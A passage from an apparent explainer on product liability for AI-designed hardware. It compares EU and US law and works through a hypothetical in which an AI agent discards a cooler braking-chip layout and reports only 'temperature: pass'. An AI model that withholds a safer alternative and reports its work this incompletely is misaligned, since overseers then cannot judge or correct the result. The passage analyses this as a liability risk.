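Someone injured by a faulty device would normally rely on product liability law, which Colorado's act leaves unchanged. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If a company fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

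In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Other courts don't have to follow this early ruling by one trial court.

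### A chip that meets its specification and fails

In the earlier braking example, the specification allowed a chip to reach 125°C, and a tool that minimized area produced a layout that reached 124°C. Suppose the tool was an AI agent that also found a layout 4% larger that reached only 112°C, but discarded it. The smaller layout passes every check, and the company manufactures it. Three years later, on a hot day, dust and ageing add 8°C. The chip reaches 132°C and shuts down, and the driver is injured in a crash.

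The car and the chip are both legally products, even if the design software isn't, so the driver doesn't have to sue the tool's vendor. Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, even if it meets the company's own specification. In many US states, the driver could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and the discarded layout would be good evidence of that.

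The driver, the carmaker and the chip company may then disagree about who was at fault:

| Who | Claim against them | Possible defence | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the specification | They set the limit at 125°C and left no room for dust or ageing | The carmaker supplied the figure | Dated versions, the source of each limit and the assumed operating conditions |
| Vendor of the tool | It knew that the tool used up safety margins and did not warn customers | The tool followed the customer's instructions, and the manual contained a warning | Software and model versions, default settings, known limitations and customer notices |
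| Person who signed off | They approved a margin of one degree | The report showed only "temperature: pass" | What the report showed, the time available, the alternatives offered and any objections |
| Chip company | It chose the tool, organised the review and sold the chip | It followed the carmaker's instructions | The tool's classification, the accountable owner's name, the agent's full log, test results and reports of failures in use |

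The driver's claim is probably the chip company's greatest risk, because showing that it took care is no defence under the EU directive. The company does have a defence if the carmaker's design or instructions caused the defect. If the carmaker insisted on 125°C, earlier versions of the specification could help show this and save the chip company a great deal of money.

The engineer who signed off could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a result they had little control over. The report showed only a pass, which gave them little reason to object. If it had shown both layouts and their temperatures, the engineer would have had a real choice and more responsibility for the result.

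The company can rerun the tool to find out which choices mattered. It might find that lowering the limit from 125°C to 110°C leads to a layout that would have survived, and that putting less weight on area does the same with the limit unchanged. Either change would then have prevented the crash, so the specification's author and whoever set the weight are in the same position as Carol and Dan, and both must answer for it. If the tool picked the weight itself, the company should trace that choice to the person who let it run without one.

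Recalling the cars would cost money even if nobody else were hurt. The EU directive compensates people, not businesses, and American courts generally don't let a business use product liability to recover purely financial losses. To recover the recall costs, the chip company would have to rely on its contract with the tool's vendor, but software licences often cap what the vendor must pay. The company should negotiate that cap before using the tool on a braking system.

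The company also has to keep its records long enough. If it followed the three-year minimum in Colorado's law, it might have deleted the agent's log shortly before the crash. Under the EU directive, an injured person can generally bring a claim until ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

A company needs the log to find out why the agent discarded a cooler layout, and whether its other chips have the same problem. It may still be tempted to delete the log sooner, because the driver's lawyers could learn from it that the agent had found that layout.
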